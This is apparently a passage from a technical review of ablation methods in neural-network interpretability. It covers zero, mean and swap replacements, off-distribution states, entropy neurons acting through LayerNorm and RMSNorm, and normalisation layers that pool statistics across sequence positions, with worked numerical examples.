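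Setting a massive activation to zero does damage partly because it changes the divisor in the normalisation layer that follows. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that such large values skew this divisor. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose a vector has 4,000 entries, one equal to 2,500 and the others to 0.2. Its root mean square is about 39.5, so the division reduces the ordinary entries to about 0.005. If the experimenter sets the massive entry to zero, the root mean square falls to about 0.2 and the ordinary entries become about 1, roughly 200 times larger. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in the intact model, normalisation suppresses the other entries and turns tokens with massive activations into nearly the same vector, whatever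 the token was. Later attention heads then concentrate on these tokens. Zero ablation disturbs both the scale and the attention, and perplexity alone doesn't show which of the two causes the collapse.

Owen and colleagues later repeated the test on a wide range of models and found that the collapse is not universal. On one set of texts, zeroing raised the perplexity of Mistral-7B from 4.99 to 26 million and that of Falcon-7B from 10.9 to 110, but that of Phi-4 only from 6.08 to 6.23. GPT-2 was also almost unaffected. The effect did not follow size even within the Gemma 3 family, where perplexity rose from 6.88 to 172 in the model with 4 billion parameters but by less than 5 per cent in the versions with 1 billion and 12 billion. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse. Mean ablation was harmless in almost every model. They calculated separate means for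 first tokens and later ones, whose massive activations differ greatly in scale. Separate means are sensible whenever a component's typical value depends on its position.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the activations to a single layer in each model, where a normalisation layer and the feedforward block after it together amplify one token. They argue that the resulting fixed direction makes attention less responsive to context. To weaken this direction, they masked some entries of the attention input to which RMSNorm gives large weights. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, scores on five tests rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. These small gains show that weakening a component can help even when deleting it would severely damage the model.

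A component that never varies with the context cannot carry information about it, so mean ablation gives the right answer about whether massive activations convey context. But a constant can still affect the strength of contextual normalisation. Removing the constant 1 from the toy network's denominator changes the responses to 4 and 1.33 and raises the context effect from 0.69 to 1.10. Mean ablation would leave this constant unchanged, so it could not reveal the constant's role. Zero ablation reveals it, and a smaller change, such as halving the constant, would too, with less risk of a collapse.

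### States the network never produces

An internal state is off-distribution if the network never produces it on ordinary inputs. Replacing part of a state can create an off-distribution state even when the replacement value is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose a network's states fill a disc of radius r, with one state at the disc's right-hand edge and another at its top. Combining the first state's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

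Swapping the pool between contexts has this problem whenever another component also carries the context. If P comes from c = 3 while a second component still has its value for c = 1, each value is ordinary but the two never occur together in normal operation. Li and Janson argue that nearly any internal intervention is off-distribution in this sense, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. An experimenter therefore needs to know whether the unusual state affects the conclusion.

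Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it has no effect on the later layers. They call it harmful to claims about the network's normal mechanism if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, a small network assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit is inactive for every ordinary input of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B input makes the network assign it to class A, as intended, but only by activating the third unit.

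Another example from Grant and colleagues is more troubling for contextual normalisation. An intervention leaves the network's answer unchanged in some contexts but flips it in others where the intact network would not change its answer. An experimenter would see an interaction between ablation and context and might attribute it to the pool. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in different contexts and reporting how far they move the network's states. To measure how far the states move, the experimenter can compare the distance between altered and ordinary states with the distance between two samples of ordinary states.

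Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that this distance is a poor guide to harm. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit fired only if an internal signal exceeded its highest value on any test prompt, so the pathways did not affect the models' answers to those prompts. Liu and Chen then altered the residual stream at one token to change the model's answer, for instance from "he" to "she". To find out which successful changes depended on the pathways, they switched the pathways off and checked whether the new answer disappeared.

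Liu and Chen scored each detection method by the probability that it ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. For the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest ordinary state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones. They suggest that a small intervention is enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one.

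A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen forced every later neuron to stay within the range it had in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version raised this to 0.73 to 0.85 in some cases but remained near chance in others. No method reliably detects unusual combinations, and swaps are especially likely to create them.

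Forcing neurons into range can also distort the context effect. In the toy network, doubling G gives responses of 4 and 2. Limiting them to the intact range of 1 to 2 makes both equal to 2, so the effect vanishes although the pool is intact. The test can help to show why the network fails after an ablation, but the value of I should be measured without it.

Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem when they used standard interventions on the unmodified models. At most 0.8 per cent of successes depended heavily on out-of-range activity, and none did when the complete state at one token was swapped. However, the same measure detected at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within range. They did not test zero or mean ablation.

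Optimised interventions were riskier. When Liu and Chen trained a direction for the swap on models with out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. They did not test optimal ablation, but it could have the same problem, because gradient descent finds a value that gives a low loss regardless of which pathways produce it. Optimising a single constant leaves less freedom to use such pathways than training a swap does, and how often this happens in practice is unknown.

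### Which replacement to use

For contextual normalisation, the main test should be to swap the component's values between matched contexts. If the component performs the normalisation, the swap should reverse the effect, and it uses only values that the component normally takes. The second test should be to substitute the mean over a balanced set of contexts, which should abolish the effect while keeping the responses in their usual range. Zero is appropriate if the component is often inactive on ordinary inputs, or if the experimenter wants to know what deleting it would do. The best constant is useful for claims about how much the network's performance depends on the component. Noise is a poor choice because it leaves the context in place.

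The methods can give different values of I without anything having gone wrong. Suppose two components each supply half of the toy network's pool, so that each equals c/2, and the experimenter ablates only one of them. I is 0.18 with zero, 0.36 with the mean and 0.69 with the swap. Zero gives the lowest figure because it shrinks the denominator, which makes the other half of the pool more influential. The swap now abolishes the effect without reversing it, a sign that the component supplies only part of the pool. Larger disagreements have other explanations:

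| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Zero causes a collapse, but the mean and the swap change nothing | The network needs the component's usual value, which does not carry the context |
| The mean abolishes the effect, but the swap changes nothing | The mean is itself an unusual value, often because it is too short |
| The swap reverses the effect, but the best constant barely raises the loss | The component carries the context, but the loss hardly depends on it |
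| Zero abolishes the effect, but the mean and the swap leave it intact | Inflated responses have reached a limit downstream |

Agreement between replacement methods is most convincing when the ablated network does something specific instead of just failing. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a language model that picks up off-by-one addition from examples in its prompt. Zero, mean and input-specific replacement of a set of attention heads all made the model give the ordinary sum in every case instead of the off-by-one answer.

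Different replacement values are more likely to give different results as more parts are removed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used values from altered prompts to choose the connections that seemed to matter for a task, then kept only those and replaced all the others. When the researchers used means instead, accuracy was 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

A collapse in accuracy under one method is also weak evidence about a difference seen under another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that sets of connections chosen on one group of inputs did slightly better on that group than on others. This advantage was significant in every model under resampling (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values and not from real specialisation. The mean-ablation result supports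 this only moderately, because its lowest p-value was 0.09. The zero-ablation result adds little in the larger models, where accuracy had fallen to 0.5 per cent or less, leaving almost no room for a difference between groups.

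## Finding neurons that act through a normalisation layer

Zeroing a massive activation rescales every other entry at the same token through the next normalisation layer. Some neurons in language models have a milder version of this effect in normal operation. They increase the norm of the residual stream just before the final normalisation layer, which then shrinks all the logits together. An ordinary ablation can show that such a neuron matters, but to find out how it acts, the experimenter has to repeat the ablation while holding the layer's divisor fixed.

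### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Most transformers use one of two normalisation layers. Let x be a token's vector of d activations, with mean μ. LayerNorm computes

yⱼ = γⱼ (xⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βⱼ, where σ² = (1/d) Σₖ (xₖ − μ)²

and RMSNorm computes

yⱼ = γⱼ xⱼ / √((1/d) Σₖ xₖ² + ε)

As before, γ and β are trained scales and offsets, and ε is a tiny constant. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the offsets. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that an experimenter can merge the subtraction, the scales and the offsets into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division cannot be merged, because the divisor depends on the vector. In RMSNorm, the divisor is the vector's length divided by √d. In LayerNorm, it is the same quantity, computed after subtracting the mean.

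The output matrix, or unembedding, follows the final normalisation layer and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row and the normalised vector. A neuron that writes in a direction at right angles to every row adds nothing directly to any logit. But it lengthens the vector entering the normalisation layer, so the layer's rescaling shrinks all the logits by the same factor, apart from any fixed offset. The softmax then spreads the probability more evenly, while the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

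Take a stream with three coordinates, (3, 4, 12), where a neuron has written the 12. The logit of token A reads the first coordinate, the logit of token B reads the second, and nothing reads the third. With RMSNorm, γ = 1 and ε ignored, removing the 12 has the following effects:

| | Length | Divisor | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 13 | 7.51 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 53% |
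| 12 removed, scale free | 5 | 2.89 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 59% |
| 12 removed, scale frozen | 5 | 7.51 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 53% |

Removing the 12 shortens the vector from 13 to 5, so both logits grow 2.6-fold, which is the total effect of the ablation. If we instead freeze the scale, dividing the ablated vector by the intact vector's divisor, the logits do not change. The direct effect is therefore zero, and the whole effect passes through the normaliser.

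### The discovery of entropy neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron of this kind in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model. Its output weights had the 15th largest norm in the model, yet its effect varied less from one logit to another than that of any other neuron. They fixed its activation at various values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values of the neuron's activation greatly increased the divisor in the final normalisation layer and raised the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. They called such neurons entropy neurons. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in almost the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation reduced the divisor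 and the entropy.

This experiment shows what the neuron can do when researchers force its activation up. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use it this way on ordinary text, and that a higher activation sometimes lowered the entropy. They also excluded the 10% of neurons with the largest weights from their random comparison set, so part of the difference may come from the size of the neuron's output rather than its direction.

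### Total and direct effect, step by step

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism on ordinary text. They ablated neurons first with the normalisation scale free to change, then with it frozen. Their procedure has six steps.

1. Consider only neurons in the last feedforward block. Their output passes through the final normalisation layer and the output matrix, with no other layers in between that could respond to the ablation.
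2. Select neurons with a large weight norm and a low logit variance. If w is the neuron's vector of output weights and uₜ is the output matrix's row for token t, the logit variance is the variance of uₜ·w / (|uₜ| |w|) over all tokens. A low value means that the neuron moves all the logits by similar amounts, which the softmax ignores. Training penalises large weights, so large weights with no apparent effect on the logits suggest that the neuron acts by another route.
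3. Replace the neuron's activation n by its mean n̄ over a reference set. The final stream changes from x to x′ = x + (n̄ − n) w.
4. Let the normalisation layer compute a new divisor from x′, and record the absolute change in the loss at each token. The average is the total effect, TE.
5. Repeat the calculation with x′ but with the divisor from x. The average absolute change is the direct effect, DE.
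6. Calculate 1 − DE/TE, the share of the effect that the normalisation layer mediates. If TE is 0.010 and DE is 0.002, for example, the share is 80 per cent.

In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total effect did not differ significantly from the direct effect. For the entropy neurons, the two differed substantially, and in some the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Neurons with equally large weights but a high logit variance would be a further control, since any large output changes the length of the residual stream.

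The mediated share is not a true proportion, because the direct effect and the effect of rescaling can cancel. Suppose a component contributes (3, 4) to a stream of (6, 8). Removing it leaves (3, 4), which RMSNorm turns into the same output as before, so the total effect is zero. With the scale frozen, the outputs halve. The share then has no finite value, and it is negative when rescaling offsets only part of the direct effect. It is therefore best to report TE and DE separately as well. This cancellation also contributes to self-repair, which a later section covers.

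Stolfo and colleagues also trace the unread directions to the output matrix. Its singular value decomposition ranks directions in the stream by how strongly the matrix reads them. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values drop almost to zero for about the last 12 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. The fraction of a neuron's output that lies in these directions also predicts its mediated share. Such directions may depend on how the model was trained. Of two versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes activations, had lower values among its smallest singular values.

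The pattern recurred in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. The normalisation layer mediated about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. So in Pythia and Gemma, most of a typical entropy neuron's effect remains when the normalisation scale is frozen, and low logit variance is not enough to show that a neuron acts through that scale.

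A change in entropy is not enough to show that a neuron acts through the normalisation layer. Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. This also changes the entropy of the model's output, but by altering the logits directly rather than through the normalisation layer.

### Repeated text as a context

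To see when entropy neurons become active, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each immediately repeated. The model can predict the repeat by copying the first passage, and both its loss and its entropy fell sharply during the repeat. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their activity substantially between the two passages.

The team then capped each neuron's activation in the second copy at its mean from the first. Capping neuron 2378 in the last layer reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent, so this neuron normally limits the model's confidence during repetition. In natural text with repeated sequences of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20 per cent. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's top prediction is right, and limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

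The signal reaches the neuron through attention. Stolfo and colleagues forced individual induction heads to attend only to the first token, where many heads attend when they have nothing to copy. Doing this to one head in layer 5 lowered the average activation of neuron 2378 in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced that head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. So most of the activation depends on a general signal that the text is repeating, and little of it depends on which token the head is copying. Adding the same average output during the first copy did not raise the activation much, so the neuron probably needs other signals too.

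Comparing the two copies changes the position of the tokens as well as the context. For one analysis, the team controlled for position by replacing the first copy with an unrelated passage and leaving the second in place. They calculated how much each earlier component contributed directly to the neurons' input. For five of the six neurons, the main contributors were later feedforward blocks and one attention head in the last layer. The induction heads' direct contribution often had the wrong sign, so intermediate components must convert their signal. Running the entropy measurement on these matched passages would remove the position confound.

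### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

If entropy neurons act through LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation, they should have no effect in a model without that division. Baroni and colleagues built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing each LayerNorm's standard deviation with a constant, its average at the time of replacement, which made the layer linear. Replacing all the layers at once irreparably damaged the models, so the researchers replaced them one at a time during 300 to 800 steps of further training, starting with those before the feedforward blocks and ending with the final one. An extra term in the training objective penalised differences between tokens in the standard deviation of the final stream.

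A second copy of each model, trained for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact, served as a comparison. The table gives the average loss on a collection of texts, excluding documents that contained tokens absent from the training data.

| Model | Original | Further training only | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
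| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 relative to the original models and by 0.01 to 0.06 relative to the trained controls. Longer training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered texts, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm rose to 130 because three of the 10,000 documents contained unfamiliar tokens or combinations of tokens on which the model was extremely overconfident. These failures probably occurred because a fixed divisor does not limit the size of the logits when the residual stream's norm becomes very large.

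The experiment supports the claim that a GPT-2 model can learn to do without LayerNorm. This is narrower than Baroni and colleagues' conclusion that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The model collapsed when all the LayerNorm layers were removed at once, which shows how much its original weights depend on the division.

Baroni and colleagues then ablated the same three entropy neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium, replacing their activations with the mean. In the original model, removing all three lowered the entropy by more than 3 per cent and changed the loss by about 0.1 per cent. The effects were smaller in the trained control and disappeared without LayerNorm. In the model without LayerNorm, the neurons still had large weights, a low logit variance and outputs in the unread directions, but they no longer affected the prediction. The loss followed the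 same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They mention that the neurons behaved differently in GPT-2 XL, where ablation raised confidence. But the fall in entropy in GPT-2 Medium is also a rise in confidence, so this exception is hard to interpret.

The model without LayerNorm provides an independent test because it blocks the neurons' effect through the divisor by a different method. Freezing the scale combines an ablated stream with the divisor of an intact one, which the original network never does. The model without LayerNorm always uses a constant divisor, and the rest of the network has adapted to it. If the neurons had been acting by another route that the frozen-scale calculation missed, their effect could have survived in this model.

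This result follows partly from algebra, though. Once the final layer is linear, a neuron in the last block can affect the logits only through the output matrix, and these neurons write in directions that have little effect on the matrix's output. The experiment mainly confirms that further training did not give them a new direct effect. The neurons also had a weaker effect in the trained control, so training alone accounts for some of the reduction.

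Removing LayerNorm changed the models in other ways. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which is consistent with losing the effect of neurons that normally raise it. But Baroni and colleagues also ablated three entropy neurons in the trained control of GPT-2 Small. Its entropy then matched that of the version without LayerNorm, while the losses still differed by about 0.06. The massive activations at the first token also largely disappeared. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of that token's vector stayed between about 300 and 500, compared with 3,600 in the models with LayerNorm. A model without LayerNorm can therefore help check a mechanism found in the original, but it can't replace ablating the original.

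Baroni and colleagues also used these models to measure how much a frozen scale matters for ordinary components. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, estimates a component's effect on the logits by multiplying its output by the output matrix and using the stored divisor. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared this estimate with the change in the logits when they subtracted the head's output and let the final layer compute a new divisor. (They call this change the direct effect because it excludes the layers in between, but it is not direct in the sense used here, since the scale is free.) The average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average effect, and zero in the model without LayerNorm. Gradient-based attribution patching was no more accurate without LayerNorm, so its errors on their test prompts must come mostly from other nonlinear parts.

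### Tests on newer models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and other models. They found that in Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write into unread directions have relatively small weights, so selecting candidates by weight norm would miss them. The researchers instead selected candidates by logit variance and by the fraction of each neuron's output that lies in the unread directions.

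Their prompts contradicted what the model had learned, for example "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could give the context's answer (Italy), the learned answer (France) or something else. In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their means and compared the effect with that of 100 random sets of 12. Where the intact model had given neither answer, 2.5 per cent of prompts switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.3 per cent for the random sets. Where it had given the learned answer, 0.4 per cent switched, compared with 0.2 per cent. The overall rate at which answers changed was at about the 99th percentile of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2. It was only at the 91st in Mistral-7B and between the 92nd and 93rd in Pythia-1.4B, so neither of those results would pass a conventional 5 per cent test.

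Tighidet and colleagues let the scale vary in these ablations and measured whether the model's answer changed. The models always produced the token with the highest logit, so rescaling alone often cannot change the answer. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which has no offset, so rescaling divides every logit by the same positive number and leaves the highest one highest. The switched answers in Llama-3-8B must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effect. In a model with LayerNorm, such as Phi-1.5, rescaling can change the order slightly, because the offsets add fixed amounts to the logits. Repeating the test with a frozen scale would show how much of the effect in Phi-1.5 comes from rescaling.

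*INTRYGUE* (2026) measured entropy instead, using conversational questions about given passages. Replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their means consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while doing the same to 50 random neurons from the same block had almost no effect. Ablating more random neurons than entropy neurons makes the control stricter, but the two groups were not matched for weight norm. The result is consistent with rescaling by the normalisation layer, but also with a direct effect on the logits.

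A third study infers function from weights, which is risky. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions further trained to follow instructions, which differ from the base models in confidence. The two versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weight norms and logit variances, so the paper suggests that these neurons cannot explain the difference. But the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm also kept the same neurons with the same signature, and there the neurons had no effect. Neurons with similar weights may still differ in how active they are or how strongly they affect the divisor. Ablating them in both versions, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen, would show whether they contribute to the difference in confidence. No such test on a recent model seems to have been published.

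### Whether this is contextual normalisation

The final normalisation layer pools only over the features at one token, so on its own it does not rescale a response by the surrounding text. But attention heads add information from other tokens to those features, and neurons such as 2378 use part of that information to change the length of the feature vector. In repeated text, the earlier copy affects the neuron through the induction heads and later blocks, and the neuron affects every logit through the divisor. This whole chain performs contextual normalisation if the neuron's activity changes with the surrounding text while the target stays the same. A neuron that responds only to the current token also rescales the logits, but not according to context.

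The existing experiments support each step separately but do not test all the steps together. Stolfo and colleagues froze the scale on ordinary text, where the target and the context vary together, but did not freeze it in the repetition experiment. They also measured loss and entropy rather than the context effect.

A complete test would measure the interaction I twice, once with the scale free to vary and once with it frozen. Suppose the neuron in the earlier example writes 0 in context 1 and 12 in context 2, so the stream is (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) respectively. The response R is the first output.

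| Intervention | R in context 1 | R in context 2 | Context effect | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Neuron set to its mean (6), scale free | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Neuron set to its mean (6), scale frozen | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Divisors swapped between contexts | 0.40 | 1.04 | −0.96 | 1.91 |

In the frozen condition, each context keeps its own intact divisor, because using the same divisor for both would remove the context effect regardless of what the neuron did. If the ablation changes I only when the divisor is free to change, the neuron influences the context effect through the normalisation layer. Swapping the divisors between contexts tests the layer itself. This test includes the influence of every component that increases the norm of the residual stream, even those the experimenter has not identified. In a language model, R should be a logit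 difference.

For a component in an earlier block, the change in length reaches many normalisation layers, and each can change the outputs of later attention heads and neurons. The experimenter can freeze the normalisation layers one at a time to find which of them carries the context effect, then freeze them all to measure what remains of it.

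## When the normalising statistics are pooled across the input

In some networks for sound, genomes and images, the normalisation layers compute their mean and divisor over every position of the current input, rather than within a single token's vector as in most language models. Such a layer performs contextual normalisation by itself, because the mean and divisor applied to each position depend on the surrounding input. Removing a block that contains such a layer also removes the layer's share of the contextual normalisation, which an experimenter may wrongly attribute to another part of the block.

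### How distant positions affect the output

Suppose a layer with γ = 1 and β = 0 pools over 4,096 positions, and the target activation is 2. If the surrounding activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the output is 2. If their standard deviation is 2, the output is 1, so the context effect is ln 2 = 0.69, as in the toy network. But changing a single surrounding activation from 1 to 2 in the first case lowers the output by about 0.001.

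Tian explains this with the layer's derivative. For a target t and any activation s in the pool S,

∂zₜ/∂xₛ = (γ / σ_S) [δₜₛ − (1 + x̂ₜ x̂ₛ) / |S|]

Here x̂ is an activation after subtraction of the mean and division by the standard deviation, |S| is the number of activations in the pool, and δₜₛ is 1 if s = t and 0 otherwise. The δₜₛ term is the ordinary path from an activation to its own output. The other two terms come from the shared statistics, 1/|S| through the mean and x̂ₜx̂ₛ/|S| through the standard deviation.

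Each distant term is tiny because one activation makes up only 1/|S| of the pool. In Tian's main networks, the pool covers 8 channels (parallel features) at 4,096 positions, and a typical distant term is about 0.00003 times the direct term, ∂zₜ/∂xₜ. But the distant terms add up to the direct term with the opposite sign. This is because adding the same constant to every activation raises the mean by that constant and leaves every output unchanged, so all the derivatives of one output must sum to zero. In a numerical check with a pool of 256, the direct term was 0.9766, the distant terms summed to −0.9766, and their average size was 0.0046.

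A uniform shift reveals only the subtraction of the mean. The terms from the standard deviation cancel when summed, because the normalised activations average to zero. Stretching the surroundings, so that each activation moves away from the mean in proportion to its distance from it, makes these terms add up and reveals the division by the standard deviation. Stretching the whole input in this way also leaves the outputs unchanged, so the combined effect of the surroundings is again equal and opposite to the direct effect.

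Perturbing or removing one position at a time will therefore reveal almost nothing. To detect the path, an experimenter has to change many positions together, shifting their values to test the subtraction and spreading the values out to test the division. Later layers could cancel the effect, so the test should measure the network's output as well as the layer's. Tian did this for a convolutional network by differentiating the whole network. Each convolutional layer combines activations within a short window, and the receptive field is the span of input that the successive windows cover. One network had a receptive field of 22 positions when its normalisation layers used each position separately. When those layers pooled their statistics along the sequence instead, the output depended on all 4,096 positions.

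### Which layers open the path

The path exists if, when the trained network runs, a layer computes its statistics across the sequence positions of the current input. The common layers meet or fail this condition as follows.

| Layer | What its statistics cover | Carries context between positions? |
|---|---|---|
| InstanceNorm | One channel at all positions | Yes |
| GroupNorm | A group of channels at all positions | Yes |
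| Cumulative layer normalisation | All channels at the current and earlier positions | Yes, from earlier positions only |
| BatchNorm at evaluation | Stored averages from training | No |
| Per-token LayerNorm | All channels at one position | No |

During training, BatchNorm pools its statistics over positions and over the other inputs in the batch, so other positions and inputs can affect how each activation is normalised. This also happens in a network left in training mode by mistake, or in one that recomputes its statistics on test data.

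Some networks apply LayerNorm over channels and positions together, so a layer's name is not always enough to classify it. Tian read the released code of thirteen published models for labelling sequences and found two that met the criterion. For another model, the code created the normalisation layer specified in the paper but never applied it. Experimenters should therefore check the code they are going to run.

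### Two ways to use the shared statistics

*Spooky Action at a Distance* (Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to show that a convolutional network can use normalisation to get information from well outside its receptive field. They gave a network 600 random numbers and trained it to output each number's position in the sequence. Its convolutions reached 64 positions in either direction, so they could detect the zero padding near the ends but received only noise in the middle. Without normalisation, the network could locate only the positions near the ends, but with InstanceNorm its average output rose steadily along the whole sequence.

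Pfrommer and colleagues propose that the information travels in several hops. Two positions with overlapping receptive fields receive some of the same noise, so the activation at one can change the shared mean and standard deviation in a way that later computation can decode at the other. To test this, they trained a network to tell apart two sequences of 129 numbers, which it processed separately except in shared normalisation layers. It succeeded only when the sequences had about half their numbers in common, which supports the idea that the positions need overlapping input. BatchNorm also carried information when it used the statistics of a small batch, but not when it used stored averages.

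The mechanism that Tian describes needs neither overlap nor several layers, because one layer sends the same summary to every position. The task is to give each position one of two labels. If the labels come in long runs, the overall proportion of each label is a good guide to the label at any one position, and the pooled mean carries a noisy version of that proportion. An observer who knew only the proportion would beat chance by about

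1 / √(2πn)

where n is the expected number of times the label switches in a sequence. The approximation holds from about three switches upwards. The advantage is 0.23 with 3 switches and 0.09 with 20.

The shared statistics help much more when there are fewer switches. On synthetic sequences with an average of 0.09 switches, a network with a receptive field of 9 positions reached an accuracy of 0.967. The best possible accuracy is 0.976 using the whole sequence and about 0.548 using only 9 positions, so nearly all of the network's skill must have come from the shared statistics.

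### Ablation and retraining disagree

Tian then measured how this path distorts an ablation. The network had nine blocks, each of which contained two normalisation layers and added its output to a running sum. The convolutions in successive blocks sampled positions spaced 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 apart, so the receptive field grew from 9 positions after one block to 2,049 after nine.

The ablation removed the last eight blocks from the trained network. These blocks only add to the running sum, so removing them required no replacement value. For comparison, Tian trained from scratch, on the same data, a network with only the first block. Each condition used three random seeds, 3,840 training sequences and 512 test sequences.

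The task was to label each position of a chromosome with the population it came from. The simulated chromosomes mixed two populations at five levels of genetic difference. The real ones were mosaics of chromosome 22 sequences from the 1000 Genomes Project, taken from Utah residents of European ancestry and Gujarati Indians in Houston. With GroupNorm, the two methods gave very different losses of accuracy:

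| Data | Loss by ablation | Loss by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated genomes, average of five levels | 0.3511 | 0.0423 | 8.3 |
| Real haplotypes | 0.2919 | 0.0181 | 16.1 |

Tian's explanation is that the ablation removes the blocks' normalisation layers along with their convolutions, and the remaining weights have no other way to extract the summary. This fits the layer count, since the ablation removes 16 of the network's 19 normalisation layers. A network trained with only the other three learns to extract the summary from them.

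The two methods can also disagree for ordinary reasons. A retrained network adapts to the missing blocks, and the surviving parts of an ablated network may offset some of the loss, which a later section covers as self-repair. To find out how much disagreement these processes cause, Tian kept the task, architecture, data and seeds the same and changed only the normalisation. These results are for one level of genetic difference:

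| Normalisation | Spans positions when tested? | Loss by ablation | Loss by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| Per position | No | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
| BatchNorm | No | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| InstanceNorm | Yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| GroupNorm | Yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

Adaptation and self-repair are possible in every row, but they produce a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.3 when the statistics don't span positions. The per-position version uses the same channel groups and the same number of parameters as GroupNorm, so neither can account for the difference. BatchNorm is another useful control because it pools over positions during training and loses the path only at test time.

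Ablation lowers accuracy by a similar amount in every row of the table. The ratio changes because the loss from retraining falls from about 0.37 to 0.04, which is strong evidence that a retrained network recovers the context through its normalisation layers. The table is weaker evidence about what caused the loss in the ablated network, because that loss was already close to its maximum. Ablation lowered accuracy from 0.961 to about 0.55 with GroupNorm and from 0.951 to about 0.51 with per-position statistics, where guessing gives 0.5.

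A less drastic ablation avoids this floor. Tian removed only the six blocks with the widest spacing from the GroupNorm network and measured how much of its accuracy above chance it retained. The average was 53 per cent after ablation and 92.5 per cent after retraining. As the populations became harder to tell apart, the share retained fell from 79 to 28 per cent after ablation, but only from 97 to 90 per cent after retraining. Retraining therefore shows little sign that harder tasks need the long-range blocks much more, although ablation alone would suggest that they do.

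The trained network loses 0.35 of its accuracy without the blocks, so it does depend on them. But this loss doesn't show that the task needs the blocks' longer reach, because a network with a much shorter reach can do almost as well.

### Checking for the path

Tian recommends training the network again with per-position statistics and repeating the attribution. If the conclusion changes, the original result also measured the path through the normalisation layers. When the removed part contains layers that pool over positions, Tian prefers retraining to ablation if there is enough compute.

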